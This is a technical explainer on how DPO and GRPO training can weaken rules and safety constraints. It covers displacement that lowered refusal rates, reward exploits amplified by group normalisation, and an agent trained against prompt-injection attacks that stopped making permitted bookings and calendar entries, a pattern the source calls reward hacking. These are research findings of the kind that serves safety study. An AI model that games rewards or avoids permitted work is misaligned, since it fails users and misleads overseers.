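Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with output vectors No (1, 0.2), Never (1, 0) and Yes (−1, 2), and the annotator prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their output vectors, d, is (0, 0.2), because they share the same first coordinate. Training therefore moves the hidden state along the second coordinate, which raises the logit of "Yes" the most because its value there is by far the largest.

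| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% | 0.693 |
| (2, 1) | 51.8% | 42.4% | 5.7% | 0.683 |
| (2, 2) | 42.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 0.673 |
| (2, 3) | 17.8% | 9.8% | 72.4% | 0.664 |

The probability of "No" rises slightly at first and then collapses, while the loss falls throughout. The policy ends up agreeing 72% of the time, even though the annotator only chose between two ways of declining.

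The example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training also changes them, which pushes the preferred token up and the rejected one down. Razin and colleagues prove that if the output vectors change and the hidden state doesn't, the preferred token can't lose probability. With the small numbers used here, training the output vectors and the hidden state at the same rate would easily make "No" the most likely token. In a real network, though, most of the weights help compute the hidden state, so which effect is larger has to be found by experiment.

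The same proof is evidence against an earlier explanation of displacement, the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that pushing down a rejected token sends most of its probability to whichever token is already most likely, and suggested that this causes displacement. But they analysed a model with a fixed hidden state, where the upward push on the preferred token outweighs the squeeze. Squeezing may still contribute in real networks. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the downward push on a rejected response once it is improbable.

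### Runs on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested the one-token case on real models. Their prompts asked the model whether it would say a given statement. After brief ordinary fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, at β = 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
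|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

Displacement was benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings, as in the last row, but when they had similar meanings, probability often shifted to the opposite answer. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the output vectors for "No" and "Never" measured 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it. Training on that pair therefore moved the hidden state almost entirely in directions unrelated to "No".

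Training used one prompt and one-token answers, so conflicting examples and long responses, which earlier work had blamed, can't be the cause. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with the IPO loss, which limits the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of answering "No" fell from 88% to 1%, while its probabilities of answering "Yes" and "Sure" rose.

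The table shows the largest drop between any two steps of a run, so the drop by the end of training may be smaller. In the OLMo-1B runs on "No" and "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five steps. By step 100, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no" with a leading space, which are harmless. The catastrophic stage was temporary, but a developer who stopped training early could have ended up with a policy from that stage.

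### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The refusal experiment tests something closer to a hard constraint. Razin and colleagues trained on 85% of about 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the pair when both responses had the same label.

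After one pass of DPO over pairs of each model's own responses, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained nothing about being helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. In one example, Llama was asked to draft an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and it originally wrote two polite refusals. After training on pairs like that one, it wrote the email.

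On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair resembled "No" against "Never". Training on these pairs seems to have made the model worse. The reward model's ranking of refusals is unlikely to have been the cause, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

The learning rate may partly explain the size of the drop. Out of five rates, the researchers picked the largest that still lowered the loss, which was fifty times the rate in their single-prompt runs. A lower rate might have preserved more refusals. But the loss fell as intended, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to stop training.

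### A similarity score for pairs

For longer responses, the analysis has to include the hidden state at every token position. Write S_w for the sum of the hidden states along the preferred response and S_l for the same sum along the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair is

S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

A high score means that the network represents the two responses similarly, in which case the theory predicts more displacement. To simplify the derivation, a set of coefficients is replaced with ones. In practice, about 69% of these coefficients are positive.

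To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, the higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that separate the responses and the similarity of their final hidden states, didn't predict the effect. CHES partly reflects length, because almost all hidden states point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response raises the score. For the refusal data, the researchers used a version that divides by length.

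Refusal rates rose instead of falling when models were trained on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, roughly 18 pairs per model. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Refusal rates also rose when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but fell when more were included. Training on so few pairs changes a model less, but that would explain only a smaller fall, not a rise.

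The researchers also tried the more common remedy, which adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. It kept refusals from falling too, but increased them less than filtering did.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the extra term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The table gives the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability. Most of Gemma's displacement and more than half of Llama's remained after filtering, yet filtering gave the better refusal rates. Presumably the preferred refusals lost probability to other refusals. So a developer can't judge safety from the preferred response's probability alone.

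Such displacement does more damage when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. A general chat request has many good answers, which may be why DPO often improves chat models despite displacement.

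### A middling likelihood works best

If displacement can be harmless, preventing it altogether may not be ideal. For *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tracked the likelihood of preferred responses and the quality of the models' answers to 433 prompts. A separate reward model scored the answers against those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

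Quality was usually best at a moderate likelihood. A higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one was associated with more varied answers and, up to a point, higher scores. The largest gaps between preferred and rejected responses didn't produce the best scores either, and DPO and IPO models with very large gaps often got worse after 1,000 steps. Adding the extra term for preferred responses, as the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron did, made a difference only where it changed the likelihood, and raising the likelihood too far also reduced quality. This evidence is weakened by the use of a closed reward model as the judge.

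Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs. The first is that the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them, rises and then falls as tokens outside the preferred response take over. The second is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random. Neither sign depends on whether the tokens that gain probability are acceptable. In the worked example, the entropy starts to fall only when "Yes" has about a third of the probability, which would be far too late to enforce a ban on it.

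### Keeping the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a term to the DPO loss that penalises changes in a pair's total probability:

λ × (log(pair's total under the policy / pair's total under the reference))²

This penalty is zero if the two responses keep their original combined probability, however they divide it. Unlike this penalty, the extra term for preferred responses can raise their probability without limit. In the worked example, "No" and "Never" would have to keep their combined 99%, which would hold "Yes" at 1%.

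For real responses, Im and colleagues first replaced each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the raw values shrink exponentially with length. N-DPO is their name for DPO with this change and the penalty. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 and seven common-sense and reasoning tests.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted: DPO → N-DPO | Change in average test score: DPO | Change in average test score: N-DPO |
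|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% → 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% → 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% → 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The gains on general tests are more impressive, since ordinary DPO lowered the average for all three models. On AlpacaEval 2, the relative gain for Llama is about 15%, although the figure in the abstract is over 20%. The penalty itself contributed even less, adding 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points in a comparison that removed only the penalty and kept the geometric means.

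The paper also helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely. In Llama trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10, so a few outliers caused much of the fall. N-DPO reduced these outliers in Llama, but the appendix shows the opposite for Mistral, where the log-probabilities of outlier tokens fell by an average of 6.0 with N-DPO and 4.1 with DPO.

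The penalty may give little protection to a hard constraint. Policies P and Q from the previous section had the same DPO loss, although Q broke the rule nine times out of ten. If each response were a single token, the penalty at λ = 0.1 would add 0.48 to Q's loss and nothing to P's. For responses of 300 tokens, the geometric mean spreads the same loss of probability over every token, and the penalty on Q drops below 0.00001. The penalty also doesn't affect how the remaining probability is divided among unseen responses, so a forbidden response could still gain at the expense of harmless ones. Im and colleagues didn't test refusals or any other safety rule.

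### Reward gaming or a side effect of the loss?

The outcome of the refusal experiment looks like reward gaming, because the loss improved while refusals fell. The implicit rewards at the end of the worked example strengthen the resemblance. With β = 0.1, they are 0.44 for "Yes", −0.10 for "No" and −0.16 for "Never". If the policy were used as a reward model, it would score "Yes" above the two answers that an annotator had compared, even though "Yes" was never part of a comparison.

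But making "Yes" more likely does not lower the loss. A policy that answers "No" 64% of the time, "Never" 35% and "Yes" 1% has the same loss as the one that answers "Yes" 72% of the time. At the KL-penalised optimum, a violation that earns no extra reward stays as rare as in the reference policy, but here "Yes" became eighty times as common. Its high implicit reward also doesn't show that training favoured it. Averaged over a policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals β times the KL divergence from the reference, so any change from the reference raises it, whether good or bad.

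On this second reading, displacement is a side effect of the loss and of how the network represents the responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) supports this reading by tracing displacement to the choice of divergence in the objective. Its replacement loss reduced displacement in experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. However, the theory covers only optimal solutions, and its condition for resisting displacement is necessary but not proven sufficient. Liu and colleagues' survey also lists the fall in both responses' likelihood separately from over-optimisation.

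The side-effect reading fits the refusal experiment better, because nothing in the loss rewarded complying with unsafe requests. If it is right, one remedy is to choose better pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of human-labelled refusals and non-refusals, the preferred refusals gained probability and refusal rates didn't fall. The comparison isn't exact, because the learning rate was five times lower, but it suggests that pairing a refusal with a non-refusal is more useful than adding another pair of refusals.

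## What preference pairs say, and fail to say, about a constraint

A preference pair records which of two responses won a comparison, but not why it won or whether either response was acceptable. What DPO can learn about a ban therefore depends on which responses were compared and who or what chose between them.

### How developers make pairs

The responses usually come from language models, and how developers sample them limits what the labels can show. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) call a preference for a trait measurable if the two responses in a pair differ on that trait. If both responses to every dangerous request are refusals, the labels can't show whether annotators wanted a refusal. The researchers trained a small network to find how responses differ in seven datasets. In PRISM, which draws on 21 models, the responses differed in tone and in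 whether they engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, they differed more in topic and values.

Human choices are the most direct source of labels. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each trait changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on the answers of two models, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found there. In the clearest examples, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly picked the less safe one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on opposing labels for the same behaviour. *Diverging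 Preferences* (2024) found that annotators within a dataset also frequently disagree over refusals, even when both responses refuse.

Because human labels are expensive, many developers have a language model judge the pairs instead. Others sample several responses to a prompt, score each one, and pair a high scorer with a low one. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The preferred response is the safe candidate with the best combination of the two scores, and the rejected response is the most harmful candidate. But if no candidate is harmful, the procedure rejects an unhelpful one, and the pair no longer contrasts safe with unsafe. If no candidate is clearly safe, a slightly harmful one can count as safe under a small tolerance and become the preferred response.

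### Four kinds of pair

With respect to any one rule, there are four possible pairs. The last column shows how a method called SafeDPO treats each of them.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | What DPO learns about the rule | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Violates | To favour compliance | Keeps the pair |
| Violates | Complies | To favour violation | Swaps the labels |
| Complies | Complies | Nothing directly | Keeps the pair |
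| Violates | Violates | Nothing directly | Discards the pair |

Preference pairs that contain no direct information about a constraint can still affect whether the policy follows it. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, most pairs consisted of two refusals, and the models ended up refusing less.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives its method by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. A safe response then beats an unsafe one however helpful the unsafe one is, and a pair of unsafe responses does not affect the best policy. The method needs more than preference pairs, because someone also has to mark each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers used about 27,000 pairs marked this way and tested the trained models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous.

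| Training | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Filtering out the unsafe winners removed every pair that favoured violation and kept those that favoured compliance, yet nearly three quarters of the responses to unsafe prompts were still unsafe. This is probably because the safe response in each remaining safe-unsafe pair had also won on helpfulness, so the policy could fit those labels by learning to be helpful without learning anything about safety. In the pairs that SafeDPO swaps, the safe response is the less helpful one, so only safety can explain why it wins. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. SafeDPO also enforces a wider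 gap between safe and unsafe responses, which may have helped, although on another test it was already very safe without it.

The perfect score comes from only 200 prompts, and a policy with a true violation rate of 1% would achieve it about 13% of the time. SafeDPO also fully or partly refused about one in eight harmless prompts. In a separate human evaluation, the safety score rose from 0.43 for the starting model to 0.94, while helpfulness fell from 0.87 to 0.50.

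### A label without a veto

A response that violates a constraint can win a comparison because annotators judge each response as a whole. Suppose one of two answers discloses a patient's name. Annotators rate it 3 points higher than the other answer for being clear and complete, and 1 point lower for the disclosure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its net advantage of 2 points means it wins 88% of the time. For it to lose 99% of the time, the penalty for the disclosure would have to be about 7.6 points. However large the penalty, a response that is better by a large enough margin on everything else will still usually win.

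According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators comparing responses with both strengths and weaknesses tend to judge by whichever dimension is salient. They may therefore overlook a banned name in the fourth paragraph of a good answer. For generic content, the paper suggests asking whether a response is acceptable instead of rating it on a fine scale. That question also suits a ban, because the answer doesn't depend on the other response.

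Developers can sometimes repair the labels afterwards. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the anti-refusal pattern was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained after the swap scored 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. A small share of the labels can therefore have a large effect, though they tested this on a reward model and not a DPO policy.

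### Length

Length is the best-documented case of a bias in the pairs becoming something the policy optimises for. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's updates encourage verbosity if the preferred responses are systematically longer. For example, the loss pushes down the probability of stopping where a short rejected answer ends. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that DPO's loss was larger when the preferred response was longer, so DPO gives more weight to the pairs that favour length.

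The explanation itself is older. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) credits Park and colleagues, writing in 2024, with linking the growth in length to a correlation between length and reward in the data. More recent measurements show that the problem persists:

- On MultiPref, a dataset labelled by people, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 68 tokens longer for one with 8 billion.
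- *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from a GPT-4o judge with a crude rule that prefers the response from the larger model. Training on the judge's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer.

Length bias is hard to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase in length to remove. The method proposed in *BA-DPO* removed about half of it. An older method, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89%, but its policy then favoured the shorter response in held-out pairs. For the larger model, the judge ranked all the methods in order of length, so we can't tell from its scores whether the shorter answers were worse or merely shorter.

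The bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct solution to a school maths problem. DeBERTa, the oldest, succeeded 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, by as much as 81% to 56%. A developer who ranks responses with one of these models passes its bias on to the preference pairs.

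Length is easy to study because anyone can count tokens. Other traits can be just as strongly associated with winning, but nobody may be monitoring them. In HH-RLHF, for example, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. They warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, when the annotators presumably wanted a useful answer where one was possible.

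### Pairs from a rule checker

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used a program to make preference pairs that all contrast compliance with violation. Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an agent that can send money, book hotels and manage files. The experiments ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the text the agent's tools return. Yu wrote a page of security rules for each of three areas (banking, travel and office work) and compiled them into a checker that allows or denies each tool call. One rule denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account history.

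The agent produced 2,351 runs on the training tasks. Yu first fine-tuned it on 158 runs that completed the task without a denied call, then applied DPO to 113 pairs. Each pair had a preferred run that completed the task without a denied call and a rejected run from the same task with at least one. Yu cut off the rejected run right after the turn with the first denied call. Without the cut, DPO would also have trained the agent against everything it did afterwards. The rejected run still includes the harmless turns before the denied call.

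To find out what the checker's verdicts contributed, Yu trained control models with the same preferred runs, starting point and settings, but different rejected runs. The table shows results on held-out tasks under attack, with the checker counting violations but not blocking them.

| Rejected runs | Rejected runs with a violation | Violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% | 35.5% |
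| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs with a denied call | 100% | 10.3% | 39.9% |

The control with violation-free failures isolates the effect of DPO itself, because both runs in each pair comply with the rules. DPO on those pairs did not improve compliance over fine-tuning alone. The control with any failures does not use the verdicts, but just over half of its rejected runs happened to contain a violation, and it achieved roughly half the reduction.

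The control with successful attacks uses AgentDojo's own record, or oracle, of which attacks achieved their goal to test whether information about attacks can replace information about the rules. It reduced successful attacks to 0.4%, as low as the checker's pairs did, but left twice as many violations. Many of the successful attacks in its training data broke none of the checker's rules, and a forbidden call counts as a violation even if the attack behind it fails.

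The violation-free control's small size, 73 pairs, doesn't explain its poor result, because training on a random 73 of the checker's pairs brought the violation rate down to 6.2%. There is weaker evidence that it matters where the rejected runs are cut. Cutting the same runs at a random turn gave a violation rate of 16.9% instead of 9.2%, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero. All of these rates count only violations the checker recognises, and the same checker supplied the training labels.

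Overall task completion held up, but in travel it fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On the travel tasks that require the agent to change something, it fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent stopped creating calendar events. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, although some of the earlier payments were injected ones that the rules allowed. The agent's use of file tools that no rule covered stayed about the same.

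Yu also put the agent in 41 situations where it could use a restricted tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. Forbidden calls fell from 56% to zero. Permitted calls rose only from 20% to 24%, and the rest of the time the agent made neither call. It still made some permitted payments and sent some permitted emails, but it made no hotel bookings or calendar entries. So it had learned to follow the rule for some tools and to avoid others altogether.

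In a separate test, the agent handled airline bookings. After DPO, it changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations, so it broke no rule about changing them, but its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%. Yu classes this way of complying as reward hacking. The rejected runs available in this test consisted largely of the same kinds of change that customers legitimately ask for.

### What a ban requires

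Yu concludes that a restricted action has to appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts, or the policy can't distinguish "never pay a stranger" from "never pay". The safe banking runs contained no legitimate payments, which may explain why payments nearly disappeared after training. But including both contexts isn't sufficient, since the travel runs included 25 legitimate calendar entries and the agent still stopped making them. Limiting the number of rejected runs per tool raised overall task completion to 43.9% but didn't improve it for travel.

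The labels also have to be right in the permitted cases. The checker refused one calendar entry because the user had asked the agent to "add an event", and "add" wasn't on its list of words that signal a request. In 26 of the 71 completed training runs with a denied call, the checker had refused what the user asked for. The *SafeDPO* results suggest that the data also need pairs in which the violating response is the more useful one but is still labelled as rejected.

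Even a dataset with all of these pairs can't give the ban priority over everything else. The DPO loss is an average, so if the network can't fit every pair, training can lower the loss on some pairs while raising it on others. Suppose 1% of the pairs concern the ban and the rest concern style, and the implicit reward gap is 1 on all of them. If the gap on the ban pairs flips to −1, so that the violating response now has the higher implicit reward, the average loss rises by 0.01. Widening the gap on the style pairs from 1 to about 1.04 offsets that rise. If the ban pairs are repeated or a larger gap is required on them, the style gap has to widen further to compensate, but it still can.

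A preference pair also cannot record that both responses are unacceptable, because one must be marked as preferred. Recording this requires a separate label for each response, like the safety labels in the *SafeDPO* data. Even these labels cover only the sampled responses.

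## How GRPO scores a response against its group

Unlike DPO, GRPO has the policy write new responses throughout training, so the reward can penalise a violation soon after the policy starts producing it. But GRPO scores each response by comparing its reward with the others for the same prompt, and this comparison can cancel a penalty.

### The algorithm in steps

One round of training on a prompt goes as follows:

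1. The policy writes a group of G responses.
2. The scorer gives each response a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. This gives the response's group-relative advantage, A.
5. It changes the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit known as clipping.
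6. It may also apply the KL penalty.

In the standard version, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If an otherwise excellent answer discloses a patient's name, training reinforces the name as much as the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, so a token's advantage depends only on the scores of its own step and later ones.

Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For each token, the program maximises the smaller of

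ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further boost once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further push down once it has fallen by 20%. This matters only if the program makes several updates on the same responses. In *DeepSeekMath* it made just one, so ρ was always 1.

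The KL penalty on a token is β × (q − log q − 1), where q is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. The program averages these terms over the tokens in each response and then over the group.

### Four consequences for a group of eight

Suppose k of the eight responses earn one reward and the rest earn a lower one. The advantages are then

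+√((8 − k)/k) for the higher-scoring responses and −√(k/(8 − k)) for the others.

The reward values don't appear in these formulas because the gap between them scales both a response's distance from the mean and the group's standard deviation, so it cancels in the division.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Subtracting the mean only |
|---|---|---|
| One response at 1, seven at 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
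| Four at 1, four at 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Four at 0.51, four at 0.50 | +1 and −1 | +0.005 and −0.005 |
| One at 0.5, seven at −0.5 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| All eight equal | 0 | 0 |

A penalty that applies equally to every response in the group has no effect on the advantages. Suppose all eight responses break a rule, each loses 0.5 for it, and one of them also solves the task. That response gets a reward of 0.5 and the others get −0.5. The advantages are the same as if the rule didn't exist, and they would be the same even if the penalty were 500. This group gives the policy no signal to follow the rule, and training strongly reinforces the response that solved the task, including its violation.

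If all eight responses comply, the constraint also has no effect, and only the task reward counts. Suppose a driving model earns more for a faster route, and the fastest of its eight routes passes closest to the edge of the drivable area. Training reinforces that route, and can do so repeatedly, because the constraint doesn't counteract this until a route crosses the edge.

A lone success gets a much larger advantage than a common one. If a single response finds an exploit that scores 1 while the other seven score 0, it gets +2.65, whereas each success gets +1 when half the group succeeds. The group with the lone exploit still produces a smaller update overall, but all of the positive part comes from that one response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, a group's update equals its standard deviation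 times the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. The standard deviation is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with four. GRPO amplifies a rare success whether or not it is an exploit, so a lone compliant response also gets +2.65 if it is the only one to score 1.

Tiny differences in reward also count as much as large ones, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same update as 1 and 0. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes little difference unless the rewards are almost equal.

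Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean reward is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others, which doesn't bias the average update. Subtraction does cancel a penalty shared by every response in a group, so the policy learns about the constraint only from groups that contain both compliant and non-compliant responses. The penalty's effect therefore depends on how often those groups occur. If the policy complies 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no compliant response, so the penalty affects only the other 8%.

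### When breaking the rule pays slightly more

A group that mixes compliant and rule-breaking responses helps teach compliance only if the compliant ones earn the higher reward. Suppose seven responses break a rule to complete the task, and each earns 0.5 (1 minus a penalty of 0.5). An eighth complies and earns 0.4 for a partial solution. The mean is 0.4875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so each violating response gets an advantage of +0.38 and the compliant response gets −2.65.

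The penalty would have to exceed 0.6 for the compliant response to score higher than the others. At 0.59 it still gets −2.65, and at 0.61 it gets +2.65. The Lagrange multiplier described earlier could raise the penalty past that point, but it has no effect on groups in which every response violates the rule. Such groups become more common as training continues in the wrong direction, rising from 34% of groups when one response in eight complies on average to 66% when one in twenty does.

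With so small a penalty, any method that maximises this reward would eventually favour the violation, but GRPO pushes towards it more strongly because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the compliant response's advantage would be −0.0875, about a thirtieth as large.

### What the KL penalty still does

The KL penalty could in principle limit such a weakly justified change. In the idealised solution given earlier, with β = 0.1, a net gain of 0.1 from breaking the rule multiplies the odds of a violation by about 2.7. But that solution uses unnormalised rewards. Bay and Yearick's formula for the average update implies that, with groups of eight, any gap between two reward levels pushes the policy as hard as a gap of roughly 1.9 to 2.6 would without normalisation. A KL coefficient chosen for a gap of 0.1 is therefore about twenty times too weak.

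Many developers omit the KL penalty. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier, which, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar text. They add that dropping it saves memory and computation. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

Liu and colleagues are right if the verifier checks everything that matters. But a program that only compares final answers doesn't detect a disclosed name, whether the policy is close to the reference policy or far from it. If the reference policy rarely disclosed names, the KL penalty offered some protection that the verifier didn't. Exploration also helps a policy find ways around a rule.

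The KL penalty is the only part of the GRPO objective that still acts when all rewards in a group are equal. If a policy has drifted into breaking a rule in all eight responses in a group, and each gets the same reward, the advantages are zero but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference's behaviour. Without the penalty (β = 0), the group has no effect on the policy.

This protection is weaker in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each iteration. The penalty then slows drift within an iteration but doesn't limit the total drift across iterations. If the policy has learned to break a rule by the end of one iteration, the penalty in the next discourages it from moving away from that behaviour.

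### Biases that don't come from the reward

An update depends on more than the advantage. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) write ten group-based methods, including GRPO, as special cases of one objective, then examine what the parts other than the advantage do.

Their first result concerns openings that several responses share. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a shorter response counts for more. If all eight responses begin with the same words, the advantages on those words may therefore not cancel, even though the eight advantages add up to zero. For example, if two responses share an opening, and one has an advantage of +1 and 100 tokens while the other has −1 and 400 tokens, each opening token gets a net push of 1/100 − 1/400, or +0.0075. If the lengths were swapped,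 the push would be −0.0075. When the shared opening is an agent's statement that it will check the user's permissions first, training could strengthen or weaken that habit because of how long the rest of each response is.

AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use to turn gradients into weight changes, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If there is no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by ten therefore leaves training almost unchanged, even in methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Scaling up the whole reward, including the penalty for breaking a rule, will do practically nothing to make the policy follow that rule more closely, because only the penalty's size relative to the other rewards matters.

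AdamW also weakens clipping. Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability has moved past a limit, but AdamW keeps some momentum from earlier steps, so the weights keep moving in the same direction. If the program makes several updates on one batch, the policy can overshoot the limit, and nothing corrects it until the next batch.

Fontana and colleagues also warn against using the loss to monitor training. At the first update on a batch, the reward part of standard GRPO's loss is exactly zero, however good or bad the responses are, because the advantages cancel. Later values mostly reflect how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the responses, so a developer has to track the average reward and the violation rate directly.

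These results are proofs about the form of the update. They show that the effects exist but not how large they are in practice, and none is specifically about safety rules. The length effect has the best experimental support.

### Dropping the standard deviation

In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported two biases in GRPO. Dividing by response length rewards each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short, and penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never solves.

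Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with each method on competition maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the growth in length that other researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning seems to have come from how the loss is calculated.

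The length correction also affects how strongly training enforces a ban. If two responses break the ban and both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 1,000-token response is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token response. A policy could therefore reduce the penalty on a forbidden sentence by surrounding it with more text.

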